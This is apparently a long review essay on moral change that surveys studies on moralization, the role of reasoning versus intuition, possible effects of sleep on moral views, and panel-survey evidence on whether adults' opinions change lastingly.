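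In *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (2019), Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues followed people while their views on eating meat were changing. One of their three studies tracked students through a semester-long university course that dealt with the suffering of farmed animals. In the other two, participants watched a short course of videos that the researchers had put together. People were more likely to come to see eating meat as a moral issue if thinking about it made them feel emotions such as guilt or disgust, or if they connected it with a principle they already held, which the researchers call moral piggybacking. People who considered morality central to who they were also moralised more readily.

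Piggybacking can change a judgment without adding any new value. A person who has always condemned cruelty to dogs may learn how farmers keep pigs and apply the same standard. Piggybacking would also explain why the doorstep canvassers had some success, since they asked voters to start from their own experience. The evidence is still mostly correlational. Feinberg and colleagues could vary what people watched, but not whether they felt guilty about it, so a third factor, such as already having doubts about meat, might explain both the guilt and the change of view.

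### Replacing several values with one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a broader change in *Value systematization*, a post mainly about how the values of AI systems might develop. In his proposal, a person comes to see several of their existing values as examples of a simpler, more general one. Someone who separately objects to whaling, oil spills and deforestation may become an environmentalist, and then see each objection as following from a concern for nature.

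Ngo thinks that when people change a moral view, they trade off making their values simpler against preserving what they already care about, which he calls conservatism. Utilitarians, who try to maximise everyone's welfare, have greatly simplified their values. Their theory gives clear answers where other views are vague, but they have to accept conclusions that most people reject, and Ngo believes this is why few people adopt it. Extending concern from family and neighbours to a much wider circle also simplifies people's values, but requires them to give up less of what they already care about.

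If Ngo is right, systematisation would explain why a change of mind about one issue sometimes leads to changes on others. For example, a new environmentalist could form views on pesticides without hearing any argument about them. Systematisation might also explain a difference between cultures. Ngo suggests that many Westerners have come to treat avoiding harm as the basis of morality and other concerns, such as loyalty or purity, as means to it. They would then be less inclined than other people to condemn taboo acts that hurt nobody. But these Westerners may have grown up with this view rather than reached it by simplifying an earlier one.

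The proposal is a hypothesis supported by examples rather than experiments. Ngo also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower, as when someone who wanted to do good in general ends up caring mainly about one cause. Without a way to predict when each process will happen, almost any change would fit the account. In Horne's experiments, people lost confidence in a simple, general principle and kept their verdict on a particular case, so conservatism evidently outweighed simplicity there. A better test would be to question the same people for years about many separate practices and see whether their answers became easier to predict from a single principle.

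### The dispute over whether reasons change minds

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people usually make moral judgments by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who decide to sleep together once. They use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Many people call this wrong and give reasons, such as the danger to any child they conceive. When an interviewer points out that the story rules out each reason, they often stick to their judgment and admit that they can't explain it.

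Haidt thinks people change their moral views mostly through other people, whose words or example can trigger a new intuition, and only occasionally through private reasoning. The doorstep experiment on immigration fits his view well, because personal stories changed people's views and arguments alone did not. The classroom results are also compatible with it, if reading Rachels made students imagine the animals.

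One reply is that people's reasons in the incest story may be better than they look. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that many participants didn't believe the assurance that the act would do no harm, so they had a reason for condemning it, even though the interviewer would not accept it. Another reply is that the quality of an argument can matter. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of the siblings. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only if they had to think for two minutes before answering. If arguments worked only by stirring up feelings, it is not obvious why a pause would help the better one.

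The case of the surgeon partly supports both sides. Participants had to reason at least a little to notice that their verdict contradicted a principle. But they then favored the verdict, which was probably an intuition, over the principle.

In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023), Oktar, Lerner and colleagues tried to separate the two influences over a semester. At the start and end of term, 137 students in a moral philosophy course at Princeton and 62 students outside it gave their views on 14 issues, including abortion, the death penalty and long-haul holiday flights. They also said how far each view rested on intuition and on deliberation. The researchers analysed the answers on the 12 issues that the course had covered. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' views changed by 0.26 points more than the other students'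 views.

The philosophy students also reported relying more on deliberation and less on intuition than before. Only the drop in reliance on intuition predicted changes of view. Students who deliberated more became more confident in their judgments but were no more likely to change them. The largest changes came from students who had relied heavily on intuition and then discounted it almost entirely, though under Haidt's theory one would expect them to be the hardest to persuade. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change minds mainly by giving people reasons to doubt a gut reaction.

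That is a plausible compromise, but the evidence for it is weak. A one-point drop in reported reliance on intuition went with only about 0.04 points of extra change in a view. People are often poor judges of why they believe something, and a philosophy course may teach them to describe their views as less intuitive. The students had also chosen to take the course. They were last questioned at the end of term, so nobody knows how many of the new views lasted.

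In a series of studies, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust found that professional ethicists, who study moral arguments for a living, behaved no better than other professors on a wide range of measures, including giving to charity, returning library books and keeping in touch with their mothers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile this with the students' purchases. Ethicists may change their opinions but still behave like their colleagues, whereas a class discussion can change what students think their classmates do. Or, as the philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested, any change that philosophy was going to cause in ethicists may have happened when they were students.

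## Whether sleep changes moral views

The students who read Rachels and the voters who talked to canvassers changed their minds while awake, but a change that lasts for months has to stay in memory. Consolidation during sleep might help it last.

Few researchers have developed the idea that sleep changes moral views. No published experiment appears to have taught people a moral lesson, let only some of them sleep, and then compared how the two groups judged new cases. Most relevant studies look at how tired people judge dilemmas, or how sleep affects preferences for things like snacks.

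### From single episodes to a general standard

During the day, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records events along with details such as who was there. *Attitudinal Effects of Stimulus Co-occurrence and Stimulus Relations*, by Jin, Xia and colleagues, summarises the systems consolidation account, in which the brain repeatedly reactivates recent memories during sleep, particularly during deep, slow-wave sleep. According to *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms*, coordinated bursts of activity then redistribute the memories to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The neocortex learns slowly and fits new memories into existing knowledge. Over many nights, it learns what the memories have in common, while details specific to one memory fade.

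A simple model shows how replay could separate the two. Suppose a nurse remembers five occasions when somebody broke a confidence. All five involved passing on private information, two involved a colleague, and one happened in a lift. At each replay, the neocortex adjusts the strength of every feature, much as model-free learning adjusts the value of an act. Each strength moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the feature is present and towards 0 if it is absent. If the brain replays the five memories 50 times in random order, the final strengths average about 1 for the private information, 0.4 for the colleague and 0.2 for the lift. The nurse might then condemn a hospital for selling patient records, although none of the five occasions involved a sale or a hospital's management.

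To produce a moral standard, though, the nurse must not only pick out what the episodes share but also treat that feature as what made them wrong. And because the brain fits new memories into existing knowledge, consolidation could just as easily protect an old view. A nurse who already regarded gossip as harmless might store all five occasions as harmless gossip. Sleep alone also can't explain why views change in some decades and hardly at all in others, since people sleep in every decade. At most, it could explain how the experiences of a particular decade come to have a lasting effect.

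There is some evidence that sleep helps people go beyond what they have learned. Jin and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned that A ranks above B and B above C. Those who then slept were better at judging that A ranks above C, which nobody had taught them. But that conclusion follows from what they had learned, and a verdict on a new moral case usually doesn't follow so strictly from earlier verdicts.

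### Dreams as protection against overfitting

Another theory gives dreams the job of making lessons more general. In machine learning, a system overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Researchers often measure this by comparing the two:

overfitting gap = performance on examples already seen − performance on new examples

Hoel (2020), in *The Overfitted Brain*, argues that brains also risk overfitting, because one day of an animal's life is much like the next. Engineers often reduce overfitting by corrupting the training data, for instance by randomly leaving parts out, and Hoel thinks dreams do something similar. Random activity in the higher levels of the brain produces scenes with little detail and odd combinations, such as a house that is also a spaceship. Learning from these scenes stops the brain from fitting too closely to the day's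 events. On this theory, an animal deprived of dreams could still memorise but would generalise badly.

Hoel objects to theories that treat dreams as replay mainly because dreams rarely repeat anything. At most 1 to 2 per cent of dream reports relate to memories of specific events, even on a loose definition. People who play Tetris for hours dream about it, but they don't see the games they played, and patients with amnesia have such dreams too. Hoel suggests that heavy practice overfits the brain to a task and so triggers dreams about it. He also cites an experiment in which too much practice at telling textures apart made people worse at it, and sleep restored their performance. In another experiment, sleep barely improved plain recall of word pairs but helped people resist interference from competing pairs. These results fit the hypothesis, but the last two concern sleep as a whole, so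 some process other than dreaming could explain them.

Extending the hypothesis to morality is speculative. A child who has learned only in the classroom that it is unkind to leave others out might treat this as a school rule. Dreams about someone being left out among strangers on a ship could weaken the rule's association with school, but they would provide no evidence about whether the rule ought to apply on ships.

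*REM refines and rescues memory representations* compares Hoel's hypothesis with Francis Crick's earlier idea that people dream to forget. On this view, forgetting sharpens memories by removing their less relevant parts. In both theories, losing detail helps only if the detail didn't matter. If a doctor's dreams blurred the difference between a sleeping patient and one whose brain had stopped working, the doctor would generalise more widely but make worse judgments.

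### Moral judgment without enough sleep

Most experiments on sleep and morality study sleep-deprived people. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), William Killgore and colleagues tested 26 healthy adults when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Without sleep, participants took longer to respond to emotionally charged dilemmas, but not to others. Sleep loss also affected how willing they were to accept solutions that violated their own moral beliefs, though less among those who scored high on emotional intelligence. Everyone took the rested test first, so some of the change may have come from facing such dilemmas a second time.

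*The impact of one night of sleep deprivation on moral judgments* (Tempesta, Couyoumdjian and colleagues, 2012) compared sleep-deprived students with a control group. All 48 students judged 30 dilemmas after sleeping at home. They judged another 30 at a retest, which the sleep-deprived group took after a night awake. Both groups judged the dilemmas in the same way. The only hint of a difference was that the sleep-deprived students answered the less emotional dilemmas slightly faster, which Killgore and colleagues had not found.

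Longer periods of short sleep seem to affect the reasons people find important. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) gave 71 Norwegian officer cadets five dilemmas, once when rested and once after five days of sleeping about two and a half hours a night. The researchers balanced the order of the two tests. When short of sleep, the cadets relied much less on general principles and more on rules.

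Principled reasoning fell most among the 24 cadets who used it most when rested, while the 23 who used it least scored about the same when tired. Part of the first group's drop would have happened anyway, because people selected for an unusually high score tend to score lower on another test. By the same logic, the low scorers should have scored somewhat higher when tired. They didn't, so sleep loss may have lowered their scores too.

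Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, found a milder version of the same pattern in 30 people working simulated night shifts. At 3.30 a.m., participants averaged 45.9 out of 100 for principled reasoning, compared with 51.3 in the daytime. The drop was statistically reliable under warm light but not under bluer light, although scores under the two kinds of light did not reliably differ. All participants took the daytime test last, so practice may have raised that score.

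Too little sleep can also worsen behaviour. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which people cheated more after sleeping five to six hours a night for a week, but notes that few studies have looked at ethical decisions.

Tiredness could explain all these effects. To detect a failure of consolidation, researchers would have to let people catch up on sleep before testing them, because a cadet who reasons from principle again after a good night's rest hasn't changed any moral view. They would also have to teach people something before depriving them of sleep. Participants in these experiments only judged dilemmas, so they had no moral lesson to consolidate.

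### A nap and a week of ordinary nights

Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017) tested the effects of sleep, rather than sleep loss, in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*. They started from the theory that rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage most closely linked to dreaming, reduces the emotional force of recent experiences. If aversion stops people from pushing a stranger off a footbridge, a nap with REM sleep should make them more willing to do it.

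Sixty students judged 12 sacrificial dilemmas and 8 everyday conflicts at 9 a.m. and a comparable set at 5 p.m. The researchers randomly assigned 40 students to nap at midday and 20 to stay awake. To discourage rehearsal, they told all the students that the afternoon session would test attention.

The students' choices about whom to sacrifice stayed the same whether or not they napped. In the afternoon, both groups rated the sacrifices as less morally acceptable and were more willing to lie or steal for their own benefit in the everyday conflicts. Cellini and colleagues suggest that these changes came from the passage of time or from the students getting used to the structure of the dilemmas. Lying may also have seemed minor to the students after several minutes of deciding whom to kill.

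The nappers were less tired in the afternoon than in the morning, while the others were about as tired as before. Any difference between the groups' judgments could therefore have come from consolidation during the nap or from feeling more rested, but neither effect was large enough to show in the students' choices. The test of REM sleep was weaker because only 17 students had any, for an average of 11 minutes, and they were not randomly assigned to it. Among those 17, students with stronger theta waves (a type of brain rhythm) during REM sleep tended to find the footbridge-type decisions more unpleasant later, the opposite of what the theory predicted.

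One nap may be too short, so researchers followed 35 Italian students for a week, using wrist monitors to estimate their sleep, and gave them 30 new dilemmas at the end. The students had become less willing to sacrifice one person for several, especially when the death was a side effect. Their emotional reactions had not softened. Students who slept for a larger share of their time in bed tended to show a larger drop in willingness to kill someone as a means of saving others, with a correlation of −0.47.

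The researchers speculated that several nights of sleep had reactivated and strengthened a moral rule against killing. This is probably the clearest published proposal that consolidation changes moral judgment. The study offers little support for it, because every participant slept. Occasional thought about the dilemmas during the week, or ordinary week-to-week variation in people's verdicts, could have produced the same shift. The researchers also explored several correlations, including the one with sleep quality, without correcting for the number of tests, and good sleepers differ from poor sleepers in other ways.

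### Preferences and prejudices after sleep

Experiments on simpler evaluations have better controls. In one method, targeted memory reactivation, researchers play a sound that the sleeping person has learned to connect with something. In *Promoting subjective preferences in simple economic choices during nap*, Ai, Yin and colleagues (2018) asked 92 adults how much they would pay for each of 60 familiar snacks as a speaker announced its name. Then 47 of them napped while the researchers quietly played the names of eight snacks, ten times each. The other 45 heard eight names while awake.

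| | Heard names while asleep | Heard names while awake |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rise in price offered for named snacks, compared with unnamed ones | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Choices of the named snack over an equally valued unnamed one | 59.4% | 52.5% |

Both differences between the groups were statistically reliable. Tiredness can't explain why sleepers came to prefer the named snacks, because the comparison is between snacks that the same person had valued equally beforehand. But the participants chose soon after the nap, and liking a particular brand of sweet somewhat more is very different from adopting a moral standard.

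Danni Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating social learning-induced evaluation updating during human sleep*, studied something closer to how people pick up views from one another. Participants rated snacks, learned what their peers thought of them, and then slept while the researchers replayed half the snacks' names. After sleep, ratings had moved further toward the peers' opinions, even for snacks whose names had not been replayed, so the replaying did not clearly add anything.

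Jin and colleagues studied evaluations that depend on understanding how two things are related. They showed 200 adults 12 invented medical products, each of which either caused or prevented a good or bad condition. For example, a product shown beside a skin rash deserves approval if it prevents the rash. They randomly assigned half the participants to learn in the evening and return the next morning, and the other half to learn in the morning and return that evening.

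The influence of these relations on people's choices rose from 0.19 to 0.22 among those who slept and from 0.17 to 0.19 among those who stayed awake, on a scale where 0 means no influence. Only the rise among those who slept was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that sleep made the difference. When Jin and colleagues compared the two rises directly, they found weak evidence that they differed (p = 0.094).

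Sleepers did forget less about which condition went with which product. Their accuracy fell from 53 to 51 per cent, while the other group's fell from 61 to 52 per cent. The groups ended up almost level, so the sleepers' advantage was that they lost less from a lower starting point, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for starting scores and alertness. Sleep made no difference to whether people remembered if the condition was good or bad. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sleep kept the general lesson and let details fade, at least after a single night. Richter and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that either sleep or waking rest consolidated likes and dislikes that people had learned from pairings.

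In *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep* (2015), Hu and colleagues trained 40 people to associate women with science and Black faces with good words, using a different sound for each lesson. They then played one of the sounds during slow-wave sleep. Implicit bias on a timed sorting task fell further for the replayed lesson and was still lower a week later. Humiston and Wamsley (2019) repeated the procedure and found no effect of the replayed sound. Both studies were small and their results conflict, so the original finding shouldn't carry much weight until a larger replication supports it. Even if the effect is real, faster sorting is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind about how to treat people.

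Consolidation might even spread prejudice. Lupo and Zárate (2019) report that, over time, people generalised negative memories of individuals, but not positive ones, to those individuals' groups. This resembles the step from episode to standard that the theory requires. It also shows that applying a lesson more widely isn't necessarily an improvement.

### An experiment that could settle the question

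A direct test would need a subject on which few people have firm views, such as the treatment of Armstrong's semi-sentient teddy bears. Participants would first judge a range of cases. In the evening, half of them would study a dozen short stories that share a morally relevant feature, such as an owner erasing a teddy's memories without asking it. The others would read stories of the same length about something else. The researchers would then randomly choose half of each group to stay awake that night.

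All participants would sleep normally for the next two nights before the test, so that most of the tiredness had passed. The test would include the stories they had studied and new cases with the same feature in a different setting, such as a company resetting a robot that cares for the elderly. Participants would be asked what they themselves thought was wrong, because asking what the stories implied would measure only whether they had learned a rule.

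The effect of consolidation would be a difference between two differences, each based on the average change in judgments of the untrained cases:

effect = (taught, slept − taught, awake) − (untaught, slept − untaught, awake)

Suppose condemnation of the untrained cases rises by 20 points among taught people who slept, 12 among taught people who stayed awake, 3 among untaught people who slept and 1 among untaught people who stayed awake. The effect is then (20 − 12) − (3 − 1), or 6 points. The subtraction removes ordinary changes between tests and any leftover tiredness that affects taught and untaught people equally.

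Different explanations predict different gaps between the taught people who slept and those who did not:

| Explanation | Memory of studied stories | Untrained cases after two normal nights | Untrained cases three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep builds a general standard | Sleepers may remember more | Sleepers change more | Sleepers are still ahead |
| Sleep only strengthens memory of the stories | Sleepers remember more | No gap | No gap |
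| Lost sleep only makes people tired | No gap | No gap | No gap |

Researchers could test Hoel's hypothesis by waking some participants whenever they began to dream and waking others equally often at different times. If the hypothesis is right, the first group should remember the stories about as well as the second but do worse on the untrained cases. Preventing dreams would be difficult because people can dream in every stage of sleep.

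The experiment would have to be large. Jin and colleagues found effects on memory of about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size in the formula above, researchers would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 altogether, and half of them would have to stay awake all night. Using each person's first judgments as a baseline would reduce the number, but probably still leave it far above the 60 in the nap study.

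The retest after three months would also be hard to interpret if the gap had closed, because the people who missed one night would have slept for about 90 others by then, and their brains might have replayed the stories on some of those nights. Cueing during sleep would avoid this problem without keeping anyone awake. Each participant would learn two moral lessons, each with its own sound, and the researchers would replay only one of the sounds during the night. If people applied the cued lesson more widely than the other and still did so months later, tiredness could not explain the difference, because the same person had slept equally well after both.

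## Whether changed opinions last in surveys of the same people

Most experiments on moral persuasion follow people for weeks or months. Panel surveys follow the same people for years with no attempt to persuade them, so they can show how often adults permanently change their views in ordinary life.

Suppose a man tells an interviewer in 2008 that sex before marriage is always wrong, and in 2010 he says that it isn't. He may have changed his mind, but he may also have misheard the question, been thinking about a niece's wedding that week, or had no firm view and picked an answer on the spot. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that some moral judgments reverse within about a week, so some reversals over two years are bound to be temporary too.

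Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of what happens between interviews:

settled dispositions: answer = the person's fixed baseline + a passing influence

active updating: answer = the person's previous answer + a new influence

In the first model, the niece's wedding affects one answer but not later ones. In the second, it becomes part of the starting point for every later answer. Neither model requires people to reason well, so someone who adopts a friend's opinion without thinking, and keeps it, is still updating.

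### What a third interview adds

The man's answers in 2008 and 2010 fit both models, but the models make different predictions for 2012. If he changed his mind for good, he should repeat his second answer. If he has a fixed baseline, either of the first two answers could be the odd one out, so he is as likely to return to the first as to repeat the second. According to *Nobody (really) changes*, "no-yes-yes" should therefore be as common as "yes-no-yes" among people with fixed baselines. When people change their minds for good, the odd answer is seldom the middle one.

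Answers on a numerical scale allow the same test. The correlations below come from two invented populations.

| Interviews compared | Fixed baseline plus noise | Changes that last and accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Second and third | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| First and third | 0.50 | 0.71 |

In the first population, people's baselines and the noise in their answers have equal variance, so half of the variation in any set of answers is lasting. Every pair of interviews correlates at 0.50, however far apart they are. In the second population, answers have a variance of 1 at the first interview, and each step adds 0.5, making the variance 1.5 at the second interview and 2 at the third. The correlation between two interviews is the square root of the ratio of the earlier variance to the later one. For the first and third interviews, that is √(1/2), or 0.71.

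A survey can tell the two populations apart by checking whether the correlation falls as the gap between interviews grows. The level of the correlation isn't enough, because a settled population with little noise could also produce 0.82. Two interviews give only one correlation, so the survey needs at least three.

### How often the change lasted

Kiley and Vaisey turn this logic into an equation that predicts a person's third answer from the first two:

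predicted third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight on the more recent answer. If people answered at random, β would be 0. In the invented settled population, φ is 0.5 because the two earlier answers are equally informative, and β is 0.67. In the updating population, φ is 1 because the second answer already contains everything useful in the first, and β is also 1.

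They applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey ran three overlapping panels, each interviewing the same people three times over four years. Only some of the items concern moral views, as they range from abortion and free speech to churchgoing and gun ownership. For each item, the researchers compared a version of the equation that fixed φ at 0.5 with one that let it vary, using a criterion that penalises unnecessary flexibility.

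The version with φ fixed at 0.5 fit better for 75 items, or about 40 per cent, which means they showed no sign of updating. The other 108 showed some, but most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6, so the second answer was only slightly more informative than the first. The case for settled dispositions rests more on how little lasting change there was in these 108 items than on the other 75.

One item asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant from rape. Its φ of 0.62 was higher than for three-quarters of the items. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all the switches were noise, about 129 of these 257 people should have kept their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18 as the evidence of lasting change. By this method, less than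 1 per cent of the sample changed for good on most items, and no more than 5 per cent did on any item.

That probably undercounts the people who changed for good. If 37 people had done so and the other 220 had split evenly, 147 would also have kept their new answer. The surplus is only half the number of lasting changers because the expected 129 already includes the other half. But 37 people are under 2 per cent of the sample, and doubling the other estimates would leave lasting change rare on most items.

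### The moral views that did change

Gay rights were the clearest exception. All six items on the subject showed updating, and those on same-sex marriage and gay people's civil liberties had the highest φ in their categories. The subject was constantly in the news during these years, and Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey think people are more open to revising their views when an issue is this prominent and political leaders are changing their positions.

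Prominence can't explain all the exceptions. People also changed their opinions lastingly on abortion after rape, abortion for women who are too poor to have another child, sex before marriage and sex between teenagers, although none of these issues became much more prominent at the time. Most other items about gender, race and sex, and many of those about abortion, showed no lasting change.

A high φ doesn't always mean that people's standards have changed. The highest φ was for confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. It was 0.95 in the panel that began in 2008, because George W. Bush was president at the first interview and Obama at the second, so people gave a lasting new answer to a question that was now about somebody else. In the panel that began in 2010, when Obama was president throughout, φ for this item was 0.57.

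The equation can also miss a lasting change. If every adult became more tolerant by the same amount, their positions relative to one another would stay the same. The constant α would absorb the shift, and φ would still be 0.5. For example, Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on legalising marijuana and attribute most of the change in opinion to cohort replacement. But *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) shows that support for legalisation also rose among people who stayed in the panels, and new generations can't account for that rise.

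### Fitting all three answers at once

In the 2020 equation, someone who gives the same answer twice and then a different one is almost no help in telling the models apart, because the equation looks only at how well the first two answers predict the third. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, use structural equations to fit the averages, variances and correlations of all three interviews together:

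second answer = α₂ + ρ × (first answer) + U + noise

third answer = α₃ + ρ × (second answer) + U + noise

U is the person's stable tendency to answer in a certain way, and it may be correlated with the first answer. ρ measures how much of one answer carries over into the next beyond that tendency. In the settled model, ρ is 0. The researchers compared the best of four versions of the updating model with the best of two versions of the settled model. They also analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 sets of data.

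The settled model fit better in 71 per cent of these and the updating model in 16 per cent, while neither was clearly better in the rest. For 69 items, the settled model fit better in all three panels. The updating model fit better in every panel for only three items, none of them a moral view: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun item is a useful check on the method, since a gun normally stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it.

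This result appears to support settled dispositions much more strongly than the 2020 result partly because the data were split by panel. A small group of people whose opinions change lastingly is harder to detect in one panel than in three combined. Fifty-eight items favoured the settled model in one panel and the updating model in another, and Vaisey and Kiley say that adding or removing a few respondents could change the result.

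Vaisey and Kiley also used the structural equations to check for shifts that move everybody. One version of the settled model lets the average answer change between interviews, so a lasting shift in the whole population could still count as settled. They therefore tried a simpler model, with no updating and no change in the average. It fitted 83 per cent of the data sets acceptably and 53 per cent well, so uniform shifts over four years can't have been large on most items.

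### Young adults and people with no settled view

If views settle in early adulthood, younger people should make more of the lasting changes. Kiley and Vaisey tested this on the 108 items with some updating, trying every age between 20 and 45 as the dividing line between younger and older people. Only 22 items showed a consistent age difference. Younger people changed more on most of these, and on some, such as whether doctors should be allowed to let terminally ill patients die, there was no sign of updating after 30.

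Older people changed more than younger people on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children and whether suicide is acceptable after bankruptcy. Perhaps people don't give these questions much thought until they have an ageing parent or serious debts. The survey includes nobody under 18, so it can't show when people formed the views that were already settled.

Education also seems to matter. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) found that on more than 80 per cent of the same 183 items, lasting change made up a larger share of the differences among people without a college degree than among graduates. College may make people's views more stable, but people who go to college also differ in age and background from those who don't.

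Someone who has no view on a question and guesses each time also counts as having a settled disposition, because their baseline of guessing is stable. β is high for people who keep giving the same answer and near 0 for people who guess. Answers about abortion were consistent, especially when the researchers combined several questions into one scale. Answers about racial stereotypes varied so much that Kiley and Vaisey hesitate to call those views either settled or updating.

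More interviews make it easier to tell people who have changed their minds from people who are guessing. In the talk *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) used data with up to 17 rounds of interviews. He counted a change as real if a person crossed the midpoint of a scale once and stayed on the other side, and as vacillation if they crossed it more than once. Someone who chose answers by coin toss would appear to have really changed half the time with three interviews, but only about once in 4,000 times with 17.

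Even with 17 interviews, a person with a firm view who gives their usual answer 95 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of being misclassified as having changed their mind, mostly because their one odd answer may come in the first or last interview. To allow for this, Vaisey also fitted a trend to each person's answers and counted people as having changed if their trend moved at least one point on a seven-point scale, a threshold he describes as arbitrary. He left open whether adults' views settle because of how people develop or because of the institutions around them.

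In his dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley (2021) sorted the responses to 544 items from ten panels into durable opinions, vacillation and durable change. He concludes that stable averages often hide much short-term instability, although some people hold steady views on every issue. In his account, people absorb varied considerations when young, and their circumstances affect which of these come to mind on a given day. A woman who has learned both that life is sacred and that people should make their own choices might waver on assisted dying for decades without acquiring a new value.

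### Noise and coarse answers

Measurement error makes updating look rarer than it is. Suppose changes last and accumulate as in the second invented population, but each answer also contains temporary noise with a variance of 1. Everybody is still updating, yet φ falls from 1 to 0.67. If each step adds a variance of only 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, φ is 0.57, well within the range Kiley and Vaisey found for most items. In that population, ten such steps, or about 20 years, would add as much variation as there was at the start. A φ close to 0.5 over four years is therefore compatible with large changes over a lifetime.

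Combining several questions into a scale partly addresses this problem, because errors in separate questions tend to cancel out. In the example with small steps, averaging six questions with independent errors would raise φ from 0.57 to about 0.70. Kiley and Vaisey built such scales, including one with six questions on abortion, and found more consistent answers but no more evidence of updating. This is good evidence that noise wasn't hiding a lot of lasting change. But errors in similar questions are probably not fully independent, because someone in a harsh mood may answer all six more harshly.

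People in a panel might also repeat earlier answers to appear consistent, which would hide real changes. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this explains their results, since many answers were inconsistent.

Coarse answer scales can also hide change. A woman who goes from strongly to barely opposing abortion gives the same answer both times to a yes-or-no question. Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change accounted for a larger share of the differences between people on questions with more answer options, but the share was still small. Finer scales would probably reveal more change, though probably not enough to make it the main reason adults disagree.

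Even perfect answer scales wouldn't show how many people a typical estimate of change represents. Keskintürk and colleagues break down the average change in a population as follows:

average change = share of people who change × average size of their changes × net direction

Net direction is 1 if all the changers move the same way and 0 if they split evenly. An average rise of 0.1 points could mean that everyone moved up by 0.1 points, that 5 per cent of people moved up by 2 points, or that 40 per cent moved by 1 point, with five moving up for every three who moved down. In simulations based on the marijuana question, quite different patterns of change could account for the same data. The simulations can narrow down the possibilities, but identifying the individuals who changed is possible only under very limited conditions.

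### Longer panels and bigger events

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that earlier findings of stability came from short panels. He used surveys from five countries that followed people for 3 to 36 years, and added a third model, in which each person's views change at their own steady rate. This model did best on 297 of 428 items, the settled model on 112, and the updating model on none. Results for the remaining items were inconclusive.

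The disagreement is smaller than those counts suggest. Lersch describes the lasting changes as small compared with the stable differences between people, and he also found large fluctuations from year to year. According to Edelmann and colleagues, the average change in his data was about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. Someone who kept moving in one direction at that rate for 40 years would go from the 50th to about the 61st percentile.

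Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that researchers should stop asking whether a model with any change beats one with none, and measure how much people change. They fitted a straight line to each person's answers and calculated:

ω = variation from people's own trends / (variation from people's own trends + stable differences between people)

ω excludes passing fluctuations. Across 609 items from seven panels in five countries, the median ω was 0.094, meaning that lasting change accounted for about 9 per cent of the systematic variation in the median item. The highest value was 0.26, and the values for abortion, civil liberties and trust in other people were close to zero. A revised version of the paper, with 610 items, reaches the same general conclusion.

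These results answer much, but not all, of the objection about short panels. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, ω usually fell, so people seem to change more the longer a survey follows them. A straight line also treats some real changes as noise. If a woman left her church at 30, condemned its teaching on divorce for ten years and then returned to the church and its teaching, most of that history would count as fluctuation.

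The American panels might also have covered a period with few moral shocks. The years from 2006 to 2014 included a financial crisis, the first Black president and the fight over same-sex marriage, but nothing in that period changed abortion law as much as the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Vaisey and Kiley accept that settled views can change permanently when circumstances change, and this happened with views on gay rights. Their results are better evidence of how adults' views behave in ordinary years than of how much those views can change.

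Small changes can still matter if they mostly go the same way. If 1 per cent of adults changed their minds for good every two years, all from disapproval to approval, approval would rise by 10 points in 20 years. If six in ten of those who changed their minds moved towards approval and four moved away, it would rise by only 2 points. Edelmann and colleagues point out that even a 2-point shift on same-sex marriage can have very large consequences.

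A panel survey could easily miss the causes of such shifts. The doorstep conversations that Broockman and Kalla tested had small effects, and few people ever have such a conversation. Even if the effects lasted for life, a survey of a few thousand people would probably detect no updating.

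## How much moral change comes from new generations

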